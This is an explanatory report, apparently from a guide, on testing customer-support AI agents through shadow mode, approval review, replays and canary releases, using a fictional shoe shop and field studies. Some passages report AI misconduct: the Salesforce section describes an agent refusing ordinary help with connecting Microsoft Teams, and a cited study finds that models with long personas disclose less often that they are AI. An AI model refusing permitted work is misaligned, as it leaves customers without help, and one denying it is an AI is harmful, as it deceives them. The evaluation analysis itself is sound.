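In Zhao and colleagues' Airbnb pilot, 40 support workers made four kinds of note on more than 5,000 live cases for customers in the United States. Previously, people at Airbnb had made notes offline on past conversations and simulations, using spreadsheets and labelling software. Updating the models took three months with the offline method and weeks with live notes.

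The researchers measured how often the notes agreed with the replies customers received. If a worker told a customer to cancel under a policy but marked that policy as irrelevant, the note and the reply conflicted.

| Kind of note | Agreement offline | Agreement in live work |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred draft | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Use of the draft | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Relevance of the sources | 0.436 | 0.923 |

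The live setting may not fully explain the striking jump in the last row. In the experiment on timing, delay made almost no difference to notes about relevance, so the speed of the note can't explain the jump. It might be due to workers having handled the case in person, or to better software. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, because a worker who relies on the wrong policy and marks it as relevant still gets a perfect score.

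The table has no row for missing knowledge because the offline software couldn't capture everything that might be missing. But notes about missing knowledge were the only kind that got clearly worse when workers wrote them after the case. If workers forget such details by the end of a conversation, they will probably recall even less when someone replays the ticket months later, although the pilot didn't test this.

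Airbnb then used the notes to retrain its system:

| Measure | Before | After training on offline notes | After training on live notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the relevant documents that appear in the first 75 results | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the first 8 results that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

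People who compared replies from the old and retrained systems preferred the retrained one 60% of the time and the old one 33% of the time. Workers' use of the drafts rose by 4.5%.

Live notes did better on every measure, but offline notes produced about 50% to 70% of each gain in the table. Some of the rest came from using a language model to remove unreliable notes before training. Without this filter, the first measure fell to 0.670, the same as with offline notes. The comparison may also have favoured the system trained on live notes, because the test cases came from live notes too.

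The pilot was short and covered one company, one language and one messaging channel. It also studied how to improve an AI system and didn't compare ways to decide when to launch one. Its most useful finding for the shoe shop is about missing knowledge, because unwritten rules are the hardest thing to recover from old tickets.

### Salesforce's first conversations

Salesforce put its own AI agent on its help site in autumn 2024. This was a limited live release, not shadow mode, because no one approved the agent's replies before customers read them. According to Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team*, the company offered the agent to 10% of logged-in users in the first week. That produced fewer than 150 conversations, and staff read them.

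Some customers mentioned "live chat", a Salesforce product, and the agent treated this as a request to talk to a person. An outsider writing a test for handoffs might make the same mistake and so mark the agent's behaviour as correct.

A fix caused another fault. The agent had recommended a competitor's product, so staff told it not to discuss competitors. It then refused to help a customer connect Microsoft Teams. Staff replaced the ban with a general instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest. The ban would have passed a test written for the first fault, because the agent no longer recommended competitors.

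The agent also cited release notes from 2018 when a customer asked about a recent update. A Salesforce manager said the likely cause was too many articles on the same subject, and the company deleted any article that nobody had used for a year. That policy could delete correct articles about rare problems. Offline tests can miss stale documents if the tester loads only a curated selection of articles. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) similarly warns that a fix can do well on a curated test set but make things worse on the wide variety of real documents.

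Developers' questions also showed that nobody had given the agent the more technical documentation. Conversations ran longer than staff expected, to eight or ten turns.

The company is describing a product it sells, and it doesn't say how many mistakes there were or which ones the earlier tests had missed. Even so, a silent run could have caught most of these faults, because a needless handoff or a reference to 2018 would show up in the logged draft, but it couldn't have revealed the long conversations, which depended on customers reading the agent's replies.

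### Rules and records that change

An offline test can also go out of date. Suppose the shoe shop extends its illness exception from day 45 to day 60, but a test ticket from a customer who wrote on day 50 still lists a refusal as the expected answer. An agent that applies the new rule fails the test, and one that applies the old rule passes. In a silent run, a worker who knows the new rule will offer store credit, so the first such ticket will show a mismatch if the agent refuses. If the worker hasn't heard about the change either, both replies will be wrong but will match.

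Live results go out of date as well. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* reports an eight-day live experiment followed by about five weeks of monitoring, and cautions that these results don't show how well the system will work when requests, product rules or connected systems change.

Real account records can be incomplete. The tester supplies a complete database for each task in τ-bench, but in a real shop a courier may forget to scan a parcel or a customer may have ordered without an account. Without a delivery date, the AI agent can't tell whether the late-refund customer is writing on day 20 or day 41, so it should ask her or hand the conversation to a person. A replay hides this problem if it uses today's order record, which may include a scan that arrived after the customer wrote.

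Offline scores can also hide technical failures. *MAD-OPD* (2026) explains that τ²-bench's usual scoring leaves out conversations that crash, and it accepts a test only if at least 90% of its conversations run normally. If 10 of 100 conversations crash and the agent succeeds in 72 of the other 90, the reported score is 80%. But if the agent caused the crashes, it would have helped only 72 of 100 customers.

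*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports on five live AI agents at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. Four of them raised the share of requests that customers resolved without a human agent. For the fifth, which explains the bank's products, the share fell slightly because some calls to the language model temporarily failed.

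### Finding the step that failed

Once the log of each step, or trace, has shown where a live draft went wrong, the company has to choose a repair. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* matches each kind of failure to a different one:

| What the trace shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| No article that the search found answers the question | Write the article, or improve the search |
| The right article appeared too far down the results | Retrain the ranking model |
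| The language model had the right article but chose another | Train the language model on the corrected choice |
| A business rule applied when it shouldn't have | Edit the rule |
| The agent asked a needless question | Change the instructions on when to ask |

Support workers do part of this diagnosis during handoffs. The software shows them up to 50 articles that the search found, and they mark any that would have solved the problem. If the right article was low in the list, it becomes a positive training example for the ranking model, and seven others become negative examples.

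The team also collected 117 corrections from failures in replayed conversations. In 53 of them, the system should have asked a question instead of answering from the wrong article. In 38 it should have chosen a different article, and in 26 it should have answered instead of asking. Training on these corrections raised the share of test conversations the system handled correctly from 86.5% to 90.5%, and adding the retrained ranking model raised it to 92.5%. The test had only 200 conversations, so the total gain is 12 conversations, and the team doesn't claim it is statistically significant.

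An AI agent might give the right refund after misstating the returns policy, so checking only the outcome can miss mistakes. *CARE* (2026) therefore describes a procedure that first checks whether each simulated conversation ended correctly and then inspects every decision in it, even if the outcome was correct. The new version serves a share of live customers only after both checks.

### Could a replay of recent tickets replace shadow mode?

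Replaying all of last week's tickets unedited narrows many of the gaps above, because the tickets come from real customers, include vague wording and mostly involve current rules. A month of shadow mode may then look like a needless delay. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* gives this view some support. After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of 1,508 conversations correct, which is within the 86.5% to 92.5% range from the offline test.

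Gupta and colleagues describe a process at Nubank in which a new version of an AI agent must match or beat the current one offline before any customer uses it. Their agent for card deliveries scored 37 points higher than earlier versions on customers' willingness to recommend the service, and the share of requests it resolved without human help rose by 29 percentage points. Across versions, offline scores correlated strongly with live results.

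That correlation shows that offline tests helped Nubank pick the better version, but not how often that version was wrong. If two versions scored 90% and 95% offline but 70% and 75% with customers, the offline test would still have ranked them correctly. Nubank also released only versions that had passed offline, so it has no live results for the ones it rejected. It kept testing the released versions with live customers.

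Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when a company could skip the live test. The company needs a record of many similar past changes, with the offline and live effects of each. In his example of a support agent, the offline test checks whether the agent's replies would resolve tickets correctly, and the live measure is the share of customers who need neither a person nor a second contact within seven days.

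With the figures Schultzberg invented as an illustration, an offline gain of x percentage points predicts a live gain of about 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5), and the true live effect varies around that prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. An offline gain of two points predicts a live gain of 0.19 points. That is less than one standard deviation above zero, so there is about a 19% chance that the change does nothing for customers or makes things worse. To bring that risk below 5%, the offline gain would have to be about 3.8 points. A closer link between offline and live results would reduce the offline gain needed. But when Schultzberg applied the method to 183 past experiments at the media company Upworthy, the link was so weak that every change needed a live test under the method.

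A shop that has never launched an AI agent has no such record, so it can't know how far to trust its replay. A silent run wouldn't show the live effects either, but it would show whether the replay score holds up on unselected messages, with the shop's systems running as they normally do. A worker would also be handling each case and could explain an unwritten rule before forgetting it.

The value of a silent run depends on the request category. Order-status replies depend on a tracking record and few unwritten rules, so a silent run may reveal little that a careful replay missed. Refunds depend on exceptions, account history and workers' memory, so a silent run is much more likely to be worthwhile. The shop should still do the replay first, so that workers don't spend time on faults that old tickets could have exposed. It should also keep some tickets unused until the end because, as *Learning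 from Unreliable Operator References* warns, repeatedly choosing between versions on the same test can make the final score too optimistic.

Gradient Labs tests its agent on replays and simulated conversations, then moves it directly to a small share of live traffic, where automatic checks flag conversations for people to review. This is quicker than adding a silent run, but it exposes real customers to any faults the offline tests missed.

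## What can shadow mode not show?

No matter how good its messages and records are, a silent run can't show the shoe shop a conversation between a customer and the AI agent, because the customer is talking to a worker.

### The second reply

In a silent run of the late-refund example, the AI agent's promise of a full refund is logged, but the customer sees only the worker's offer of store credit. She accepts the credit and asks how to send the shoes back. The AI agent reads the conversation, including the worker's offer, and drafts correct instructions. She then asks how long the credit lasts, and the AI agent finds the answer on a help page. Two of the three logged drafts are correct.

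If the AI agent had answered alone, the customer would have read its promise of a refund, and her second message might have asked when the money would arrive. The agent would then have had to take the promise back or give a date for a refund the shop doesn't owe. Her third message might have been a complaint with the promise pasted into it. The silent run doesn't test how the agent would handle either message. The worker's reply also gave the agent the rule it lacked, which is why its second draft was right, and the agent won't have a worker's reply to draw on after launch.

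Only the first draft on each ticket is a fair test of the AI agent, because later drafts test how well it continues a conversation that a competent person started. Replays of old tickets have the same weakness. The shop should report accuracy on first drafts separately, and it shouldn't count a ticket as resolved by the AI agent just because every draft was correct.

### How mistakes compound

Researchers saw this problem earlier in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's decisions. Suppose a program learns to steer in a racing game from a good driver's laps. Nearly all its examples come from the middle of the road. If a small mistake takes it to the edge, where the driver never went, it has no example of how to get back, so it drifts further off course.

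*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a program that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert gets into. When the program acts alone, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, rather than the Tε one might expect. With a 5% error rate and four replies, that is up to 0.8 mistakes per conversation instead of 0.2. This is a worst case, and an agent that recovers quickly does much better. The argument also applies to a silent run, because the tester measures the agent's error rate in conversations that a human handled.

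An invented example shows how much recovery matters. Suppose the AI agent gets 5% of replies wrong when its previous reply was right, and the shop wants to know how likely each reply in a conversation is to be wrong.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent log | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Live, if the agent recovers from a mistake half the time | 5% | 7.3% | 8.3% | 8.7% |
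| Live, if it never recovers | 5% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 18.5% |

The silent log looks the same in both live cases, so the shop can't tell from it which one it will get.

There is some evidence that language models recover poorly from wrong answers earlier in a conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, reports that most models keep building on a wrong answer once it is in the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that tests overestimate performance when the tester can score each turn in isolation. Both papers are from last year, and models have improved since.

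Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested both newer and older models. They took finished conversations about tasks such as coding and arithmetic, kept the user's messages, and replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then chose 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task given in a single message, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. Each conversation had about six replies to try, so luck probably explains some of these improvements, and most replacements changed nothing. A model's earlier replies seem to seriously harm some conversations but not many others.

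Li and colleagues point out that their method leaves out how users would have adapted to different replies, and a silent run does too. In customer service, this could make the AI agent look worse or better than it would in live use, because a customer may correct the agent ("no, I ordered the blue pair") or believe it and act on what it wrote.

### Approval helps until the reviewer edits

In approval mode, the customer does respond to the AI agent's words if the reviewer sends them unchanged. For example, if the AI agent asks for a photo of the shoes and the reviewer approves the message, the customer may send a photo or object to the request. The AI agent's second draft then tests how well it handles the customer's response to its first.

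But suppose the reviewer changes "refund to your card" to "store credit". The correction helps the customer, but the agent then continues from a conversation that a person has corrected, as it did in the silent run. The shop learns what the agent does after its own mistake only when the reviewer misses one.

The shop loses the most evidence on refunds, where it needs evidence most. If each reply's chance of approval is independent of the others, the acceptance rates from the shop's example day imply that the chance of a fourth draft following three unedited ones is 73% for order status, 34% for returns and 6% for refunds. The conversations that get that far aren't a fair sample either, because they are the ones in which reviewers saw nothing to change. The shop can recover some of the lost conversations by separating edits to wording from edits to the decision, because a friendlier greeting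 is unlikely to change what the customer asks next.

DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy for compounding error, resembles approval mode. It lets the program act, records the situations it gets into, and asks the expert what to do in each. It can also give the expert control part of the time, because an early version of the program may get into situations that a better one would never reach. Unlike a DAgger expert, who can name the right move while the program carries on with the wrong one, a reviewer can't knowingly let a wrong reply go to a customer.

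The shop can still test offline how an AI agent responds after making a mistake. It can take a draft that a reviewer rejected, treat it as sent, and have a simulated customer reply. This is a simple way to find an agent that defends its mistakes. It won't reliably measure how often the agent recovers, because simulated customers are usually easier to deal with than real ones.

### Taobao's customers answer the AI agent

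In August 2024, the Chinese shopping site Taobao let an AI agent write to customers directly while a worker watched. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report what happened. Nobody approved the replies in advance, so this was the kind of arrangement that might follow shadow mode. (Taobao had earlier given its workers AI-written suggestions, the subject of Ni (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*.)

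Alibaba, which owns Taobao, randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise the AI agent on chats about standard problems for 17 days. They handled all their other chats themselves, and the remaining 345 workers did not use the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, apparently including those from the two-week baseline period before the AI agent started. Only 5.8% of the chats were about standard problems.

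Two programs monitored the AI agent's chats. One looked for signs of frustration and the other for requests beyond the agent's abilities, and either could transfer the chat to the worker. The worker could also step in unprompted.

Average chat length fell by about 3% overall, with no clear change in customers' ratings or in the share who came back about the same problem within seven days. The standard chats became about 15% shorter, and their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The workers' other chats became about 2% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, possibly because workers with an AI agent switched away from those chats less often.

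Wang and colleagues then matched 11,069 of the AI agent's chats with similar chats from the workers who had no AI agent. The changes in length below are percentages converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates.

| How the AI agent's chat went | Chats | Length | Rating | Came back within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 3,874 | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| A program transferred it for a technical reason | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
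| The worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| A program transferred it because of frustration | 954 | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |

When the request was simply too hard for the AI agent, the worker could still resolve the chat, though it took some extra time. When the customer was already frustrated, the chat took 50% longer than one handled only by a human, and the customer was less satisfied and more likely to contact support again.

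One chat in the paper shows how frustration can start. A customer who had paid 653 for a product was refunded 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. The customer asked again where the money was. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid the rest. In a silent run, a worker would have answered from the start, and might have explained the fee before the AI agent wrote its later drafts.

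Rescue went badly with frustrated customers because the transfers came late, after several useless exchanges, and because workers did less after taking over. They sent 8.9 messages on average, against 10.0 after a technical transfer, and a language model that scored the transcripts rated them proactive in 44% of chats, against 58%. Wang and colleagues suggest learned helplessness, the habit of giving up when effort seems pointless. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says workers know how hard such a customer is to win back and put in less effort. This explanation is an inference from behaviour, and the differences are modest. Customers who have lost patience may also just stop answering.

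Pay may have mattered too. Workers earned a bonus for quality on their ordinary chats, but Wang and colleagues mention only payment by volume for standard chats. The difference in pay can't explain the whole pattern, because the same pay applied to technical transfers, where rescue worked.

The comparison probably exaggerates the failure. The researchers matched chats on how they began, including the tone of the customer's first message. But the frustrated group contains only chats that later went wrong, while the matched human chats include many that went smoothly, so some of the 0.93-point gap would appear even if workers were good at rescuing chats. Only 446 of the chats in the comparison had a rating.

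That bias should have the opposite effect on chats that the AI agent finished alone, since these were presumably the easy ones. Yet their ratings fell by 0.86 points, even though customers came back no more often than after a purely human chat. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's communication style. This is probably the most worrying row of the table for a company in shadow mode, because many of the drafts would have looked fine to a reviewer checking whether they solved the problem.

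### Newer field evidence

Taobao's system dates from 2024, and today's models are much stronger. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* reports an eight-day experiment at T-Tech that compared an agent using a 2026 model with an older scripted bot. Both answered questions about referral programmes, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The agent raised the share of conversations closed without a person from 63.3% to 80.8% and lowered the share of customers who came back within 48 hours from 34.1% to 28.9%. Experts found critical errors in only 0.7% of the answers they reviewed. These are good results, but they don't show how the agent compares with people, which is the comparison Taobao made.

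An earlier T-Tech trial suggests that a silent run could pick the wrong version of an agent if it scores drafts by their likeness to workers' replies. The team had trained one version to resemble the company's support workers in content and style. An automatic judge, calibrated against human ratings, rated this version higher in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. With real customers, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a person, while the lower-rated version closed 84.4%. Offline scores did track live results at Nubank, so the problem may be the use of likeness as the measure.

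Nubank's results also suggest that the gap in satisfaction hasn't closed. Gupta and colleagues report that, for all five agents, customers were less willing to recommend the service after a conversation with an AI agent than after one with expert staff. The gap ranged from 1.1 points for card management to 23.6 for debt. The two groups of conversations aren't equivalent, because staff receive the ones that the AI agent gives up on, but if anything that should lower the staff's scores.

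None of these studies was designed to compare rescuing technical failures with rescuing frustrated customers. The only evidence on that comparison is still one experiment with a 2024 system.

### When customers know it is a machine

Shadow mode cannot fully show how customers would react to an AI agent. In a silent run, they never see its replies. In approval mode, customers will mostly react as they would to a person if the replies are signed with the reviewer's name. If the replies are signed with the AI agent's name, customers can react to a machine, but they won't see its worst drafts because a reviewer has removed them.

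It's unclear how much this matters. In a 2019 experiment on loan renewals, chatbots sold as well as proficient workers when customers didn't know they were chatbots, but telling customers at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites that result but reports a very different one. On 20 websites with staffed chat, a sales agent that introduced itself as an AI sold to 11.26% of the visitors who talked to it, and human staff sold to 11.20%. The company that makes the agent ran the study, which had no undisclosed AI for comparison, and shopping isn't the same as asking for a refund. Still, the study suggests that the shoe shop shouldn't rely on the 2019 figure.

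Leaving out the label may make little difference. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of persuasion, 98% of participants who saw no label still said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. But they were discussing policy in a survey, and a customer worried about her money may be less attentive.

Some customers will ask whether they're talking to an AI. A worker in a silent run answers that question herself, and a reviewer can correct a bad answer. An AI agent on its own may not answer truthfully. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that models disclosed that they were AI less often when their instructions contained a longer persona description, even if those instructions didn't mention the question. The shop can test this offline by asking the agent directly, but that won't show how many customers will leave when they hear the answer.

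### Speed, exploitation and real refunds

Approval also hides the effect of fast replies, because the customer has to wait for a reviewer however quickly the AI agent drafts. This wait can help when customers send a request in pieces ("hi", then "my order", then the actual problem), as many do, because all three messages may arrive before the reviewer opens the draft. An AI agent that replies immediately may answer the "hi" and then interrupt the remaining messages.

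Faster replies aren't always better for the customer, either. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, covers Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas's field experiment on AI-assisted chat. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the AI improved speed and customers' mood in some chats but did poorly when the company had already failed the customer.

Customers can't exploit an AI agent whose offers never reach them, and a reviewer will stop many attempts in approval mode. Testers can find out offline whether a trick works, but not how many customers will try it once real money is available. *When AI Decides*, by Fang, Yuan and Zhang, studied nearly one million customers of a large online shopping platform. Some got AI-generated offers of a partial refund without having to return the goods. The policy was profitable overall, and these customers bought more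 afterwards, but they also showed signs of strategic behaviour. Neither change in behaviour could have appeared if the platform had only logged the offers.

The same goes for any action that the shop blocks in shadow mode. Suppose the AI agent plans to cancel an order and the software returns a fake success. The real order stays open, and the customer's next message may be about a parcel from an order that the agent treats as cancelled. Shadow mode also doesn't show what happens when the agent retries a real action. Gupta and colleagues warn that a language model may repeat a call when the first result is unclear, so every action needs to be safe to repeat. A test store can reveal a double refund, but it won't reproduce the payment provider's occasional outages and slowdowns.

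Finally, shadow mode can't show what happens when nobody is reviewing the replies. Suppose the courier changes its tracking codes at midnight and the AI agent starts telling customers that their parcels are lost. In approval mode, a reviewer would probably notice within a few drafts. If the shop's 500 daily order-status questions arrive evenly and staff start at nine, an unsupervised agent would mislead about 190 customers before anyone arrived. The shop can prepare for this by running its automatic alarms during shadow mode and counting how many of the errors that reviewers correct also trigger an alarm. It still won't know how well the alarms and the staff work together until the agent is sending replies without approval.

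### Which questions need a canary release?

What these gaps have in common is that the answer depends on the AI agent's own words or actions reaching someone. More weeks of shadow mode won't fill them. For the shoe shop, the questions divide like this:

| Question | Where the shop can find out |
|---|---|
| Is the first reply correct? | Silent run |
| Are later replies correct when the earlier ones were good? | Approval mode |
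| Does the AI agent recover from its own mistakes? | Simulated customers for obvious faults, then a canary release |
| Do customers accept a machine that answers at once? | Canary release |
| Do problems stay solved without a reviewer? | Canary release |
| Do staff take over before the customer is angry? | Canary release |
| Do real refunds have the expected effects? | Test store, then a canary release |
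| Do customers learn to exploit the agent? | A large canary release that runs for months |

Once reviewers send 98% of drafts unchanged, approval mode is nearly a canary release for testing multi-turn conversations, since very few of them would contain an edit. It still differs from a canary release in reply speed and in having a reviewer. Taobao's ratings are also a reason not to assume that customers will like a reply just because a worker would have approved it.

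A canary release also has limits. To measure the AI agent's effect, the shop has to choose at random which customers it serves and compare them with customers served by people in the same weeks. The shop should count customers who return with the same problem as well as ask for ratings, because the two measures gave different results at Taobao. Ratings may take a long time to collect. If the AI agent gets 1% of the shop's 1,000 daily tickets and 17% of customers leave a rating, as they did at Taobao, the shop will get fewer than two ratings a day. A trick that works on the AI agent may also not spread among ten customers a day, so a canary release without exploitation is little evidence that customers won't exploit the agent after full launch.

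## How far can a reviewer's approval be trusted?

In approval mode, the shoe shop gets a decision on every draft, but the decision doesn't prove whether the draft was right, because reviewers sometimes correct or reject good drafts and approve bad ones. One reviewer rewrites a correct reply about delivery times because she dislikes its opening, which makes the AI agent look worse than it is. Another approves the full refund to the late customer's card because the queue is long and the previous 40 drafts were fine, which makes the agent look better than it is.

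### The arithmetic of imperfect review

Let e be the AI agent's error rate, the share of its drafts that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that reviewers stop or correct. Let f be the false-rejection rate, the share of good drafts that they reject or rewrite. Reviewers flag a share of all drafts equal to ec + (1 − e)f. The share of all drafts that are wrong and still reach customers is e(1 − c).

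Suppose e is 5%, c is 60% and f is 10%. Out of 1,000 drafts, the reviewers would decide as follows:

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Good drafts | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All drafts | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The AI agent's error rate is 5%, or 50 wrong replies in 1,000 drafts. Reviewers flag 12.5% of the drafts, but only 24% of the flagged drafts are wrong, so counting every flag as an error overstates the error rate. Reviewers also approve some wrong replies, which make up 2% of all drafts. Once review ends, customers will also get the wrong replies that reviewers now catch, so the error rate they see will rise from 2% to 5%, and complaints will rise too.

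Very different AI agents can produce the same flagged share. In these three invented shops, reviewers flag about 12.5% of drafts:

| | Error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | False-rejection rate (f) | Escaped errors during review | Errors after review ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | 5% | 60% | 10% | 2.0% | 5% |
| Shop B, with a worse AI agent and less careful reviewers | 10% | 35% | 10% | 6.5% | 10% |
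| Shop C, with a better AI agent and fussier reviewers | 1% | 60% | 12% | 0.4% | 1% |

If a shop knows c and f, it can calculate its error rate from the flagged share: e = (flagged share − f) / (c − f). For shop A, that is 2.5% divided by 50%, or 5%. The result depends heavily on f because most drafts are good, so needless rejections easily outnumber real catches. If shop A mistakenly used 8% for f, it would calculate an error rate of 8.7%, and if it used 12%, it would get 1.0%. A mistake about c changes the result less, since a catch rate of 50% would give 6.3% and one of 70% would give 4.2%.

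The acceptance rate can also rise because reviewers are tired. Suppose shop A's catch rate falls from 60% to 30% and its false-rejection rate from 10% to 5%. Reviewers now approve about 94% of drafts instead of 87.5%. A manager could mistake this for improvement in the AI agent, even though escaped errors have risen from 2% to 3.5%. A low catch rate also means the shop has to review more resolutions before launch.

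An edit doesn't prove that the reviewer caught an error, either. If she changes "Hi" to "Dear Anna" but leaves in a mistaken promise of a refund, the log shows an edited draft and the customer still gets the error. The shop should count an error as caught only if the reviewer corrected it.

### Good drafts that reviewers don't want

Much of the field evidence on approving drafts comes from hospitals, where AI systems draft replies to patients' messages and a clinician decides what to send. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of these tools. In three of the live pilots, clinicians used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. In one of these, use rose to 35.8% at a follow-up that also included nurses, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure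 messaging through patient portals* also reports low use in live pilots and a near-universal need for edits.

Low use doesn't show that the drafts were wrong, because clinicians disagree about which drafts are usable. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary-care physicians in New York rated replies written by AI and by health professionals. Hu and colleagues note that the AI drafts came from a silent run, so nobody had seen them before. When two or more physicians rated the same reply, their agreement on whether it was usable was 0.012, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. Only 86 replies had more than one rater, and the physicians were volunteers. Still, with agreement that low, whether a draft was used would depend largely on which clinician opened it.

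*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* found a similar spread among clinicians who assessed draft letters to cancer patients, and suggests that the clinicians have different thresholds for drafts of equal quality. T-Tech's rejections over preference and optional steps show that customer support has this problem too.

The measured rate of use also depends on what counts as using a draft. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians started from the AI's draft 58% of the time, but more than half of those final messages had less than a 10% word match with the draft, perhaps because some clinicians had clicked the wrong button. They kept a meaningful part of the draft in only 227 of the 919 replies (25%). Among the larger departments,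 the share of replies that started from a draft ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics, although the AI used the same instructions for every department. A shop that reports one combined figure for its returns and complaints teams could hide a difference like this.

Better models should reduce the number of unwanted drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system wrote them. On a five-point scale, drafts from Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software, averaged 2.95. Drafts from two hospital-managed systems, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to edit these drafts less. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. However, the researchers selected the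 messages and didn't measure editing time.

### Bad drafts that reviewers approve

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves the refund to the card. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. If a customer reports a split shoe and a missing discount and the draft covers only the shoe, the reviewer may forget the discount too.

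Anchoring is a related habit, in which a first answer pulls later judgments towards it. A reviewer who reads "full refund" first may think about how to word the refund and never ask whether the shop owes one.

Hu and colleagues describe a simulation in which an AI drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts risked severe harm or death. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), citing Biro and colleagues (2025) among others, warns that drafts may contain clinically significant errors and that clinicians may send poor passages unedited.

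Clinicians filter out some of these drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used language models to look for errors and found 0.27 per draft among those clinicians had used, against a comparison figure of 0.69. Many of these errors may have been harmless, since the paper counts faults such as a lack of empathy or a message that is too short. The figures also don't show whether clinicians corrected the remaining errors before sending. Omissions are especially hard to catch, because a busy clinician has to think beyond the patient's question and remember what else the reply should cover.

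To measure a catch rate, someone must know which answers are wrong before the reviewers see them. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong suggestions alongside mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

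| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions may have improved their accuracy, which would explain part of the gap between their results with correct and incorrect suggestions. The radiologists were also choosing a category for each image in an experiment, whereas a customer-service reviewer checks a written reply to a real person.

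Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays alone and then saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. If that AI were wrong 5% of the time, their accuracy would still rise by about 12 points overall. So a shop can have good reason to give its workers drafts even though their approvals are a poor measure of the AI agent.

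*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to judge whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, the experts changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. They were right to change it in 29 cases and wrong in 38. The researchers report the 38 wrong changes as an automation-bias rate of about 7%. That rate is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't imply that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. A catch rate would count only the assessments in which the AI was wrong.

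### Does checking take less time than writing?

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the better-controlled tests. At UC San Diego, 52 physicians volunteered to receive drafts. The researchers randomly chose 25 to start at once and 27 to start three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who got no drafts. Across 10,679 replies, drafts increased the time physicians spent reading before replying by 21.8%, or about five seconds per message. Replies grew 17.9% longer, but the time spent writing them didn't clearly change.

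The Dutch study measured the same trade-off. These are median times, so the parts don't add up to the totals:

| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Started from the draft and discarded nearly all of it | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Started from the draft and kept at least a tenth | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

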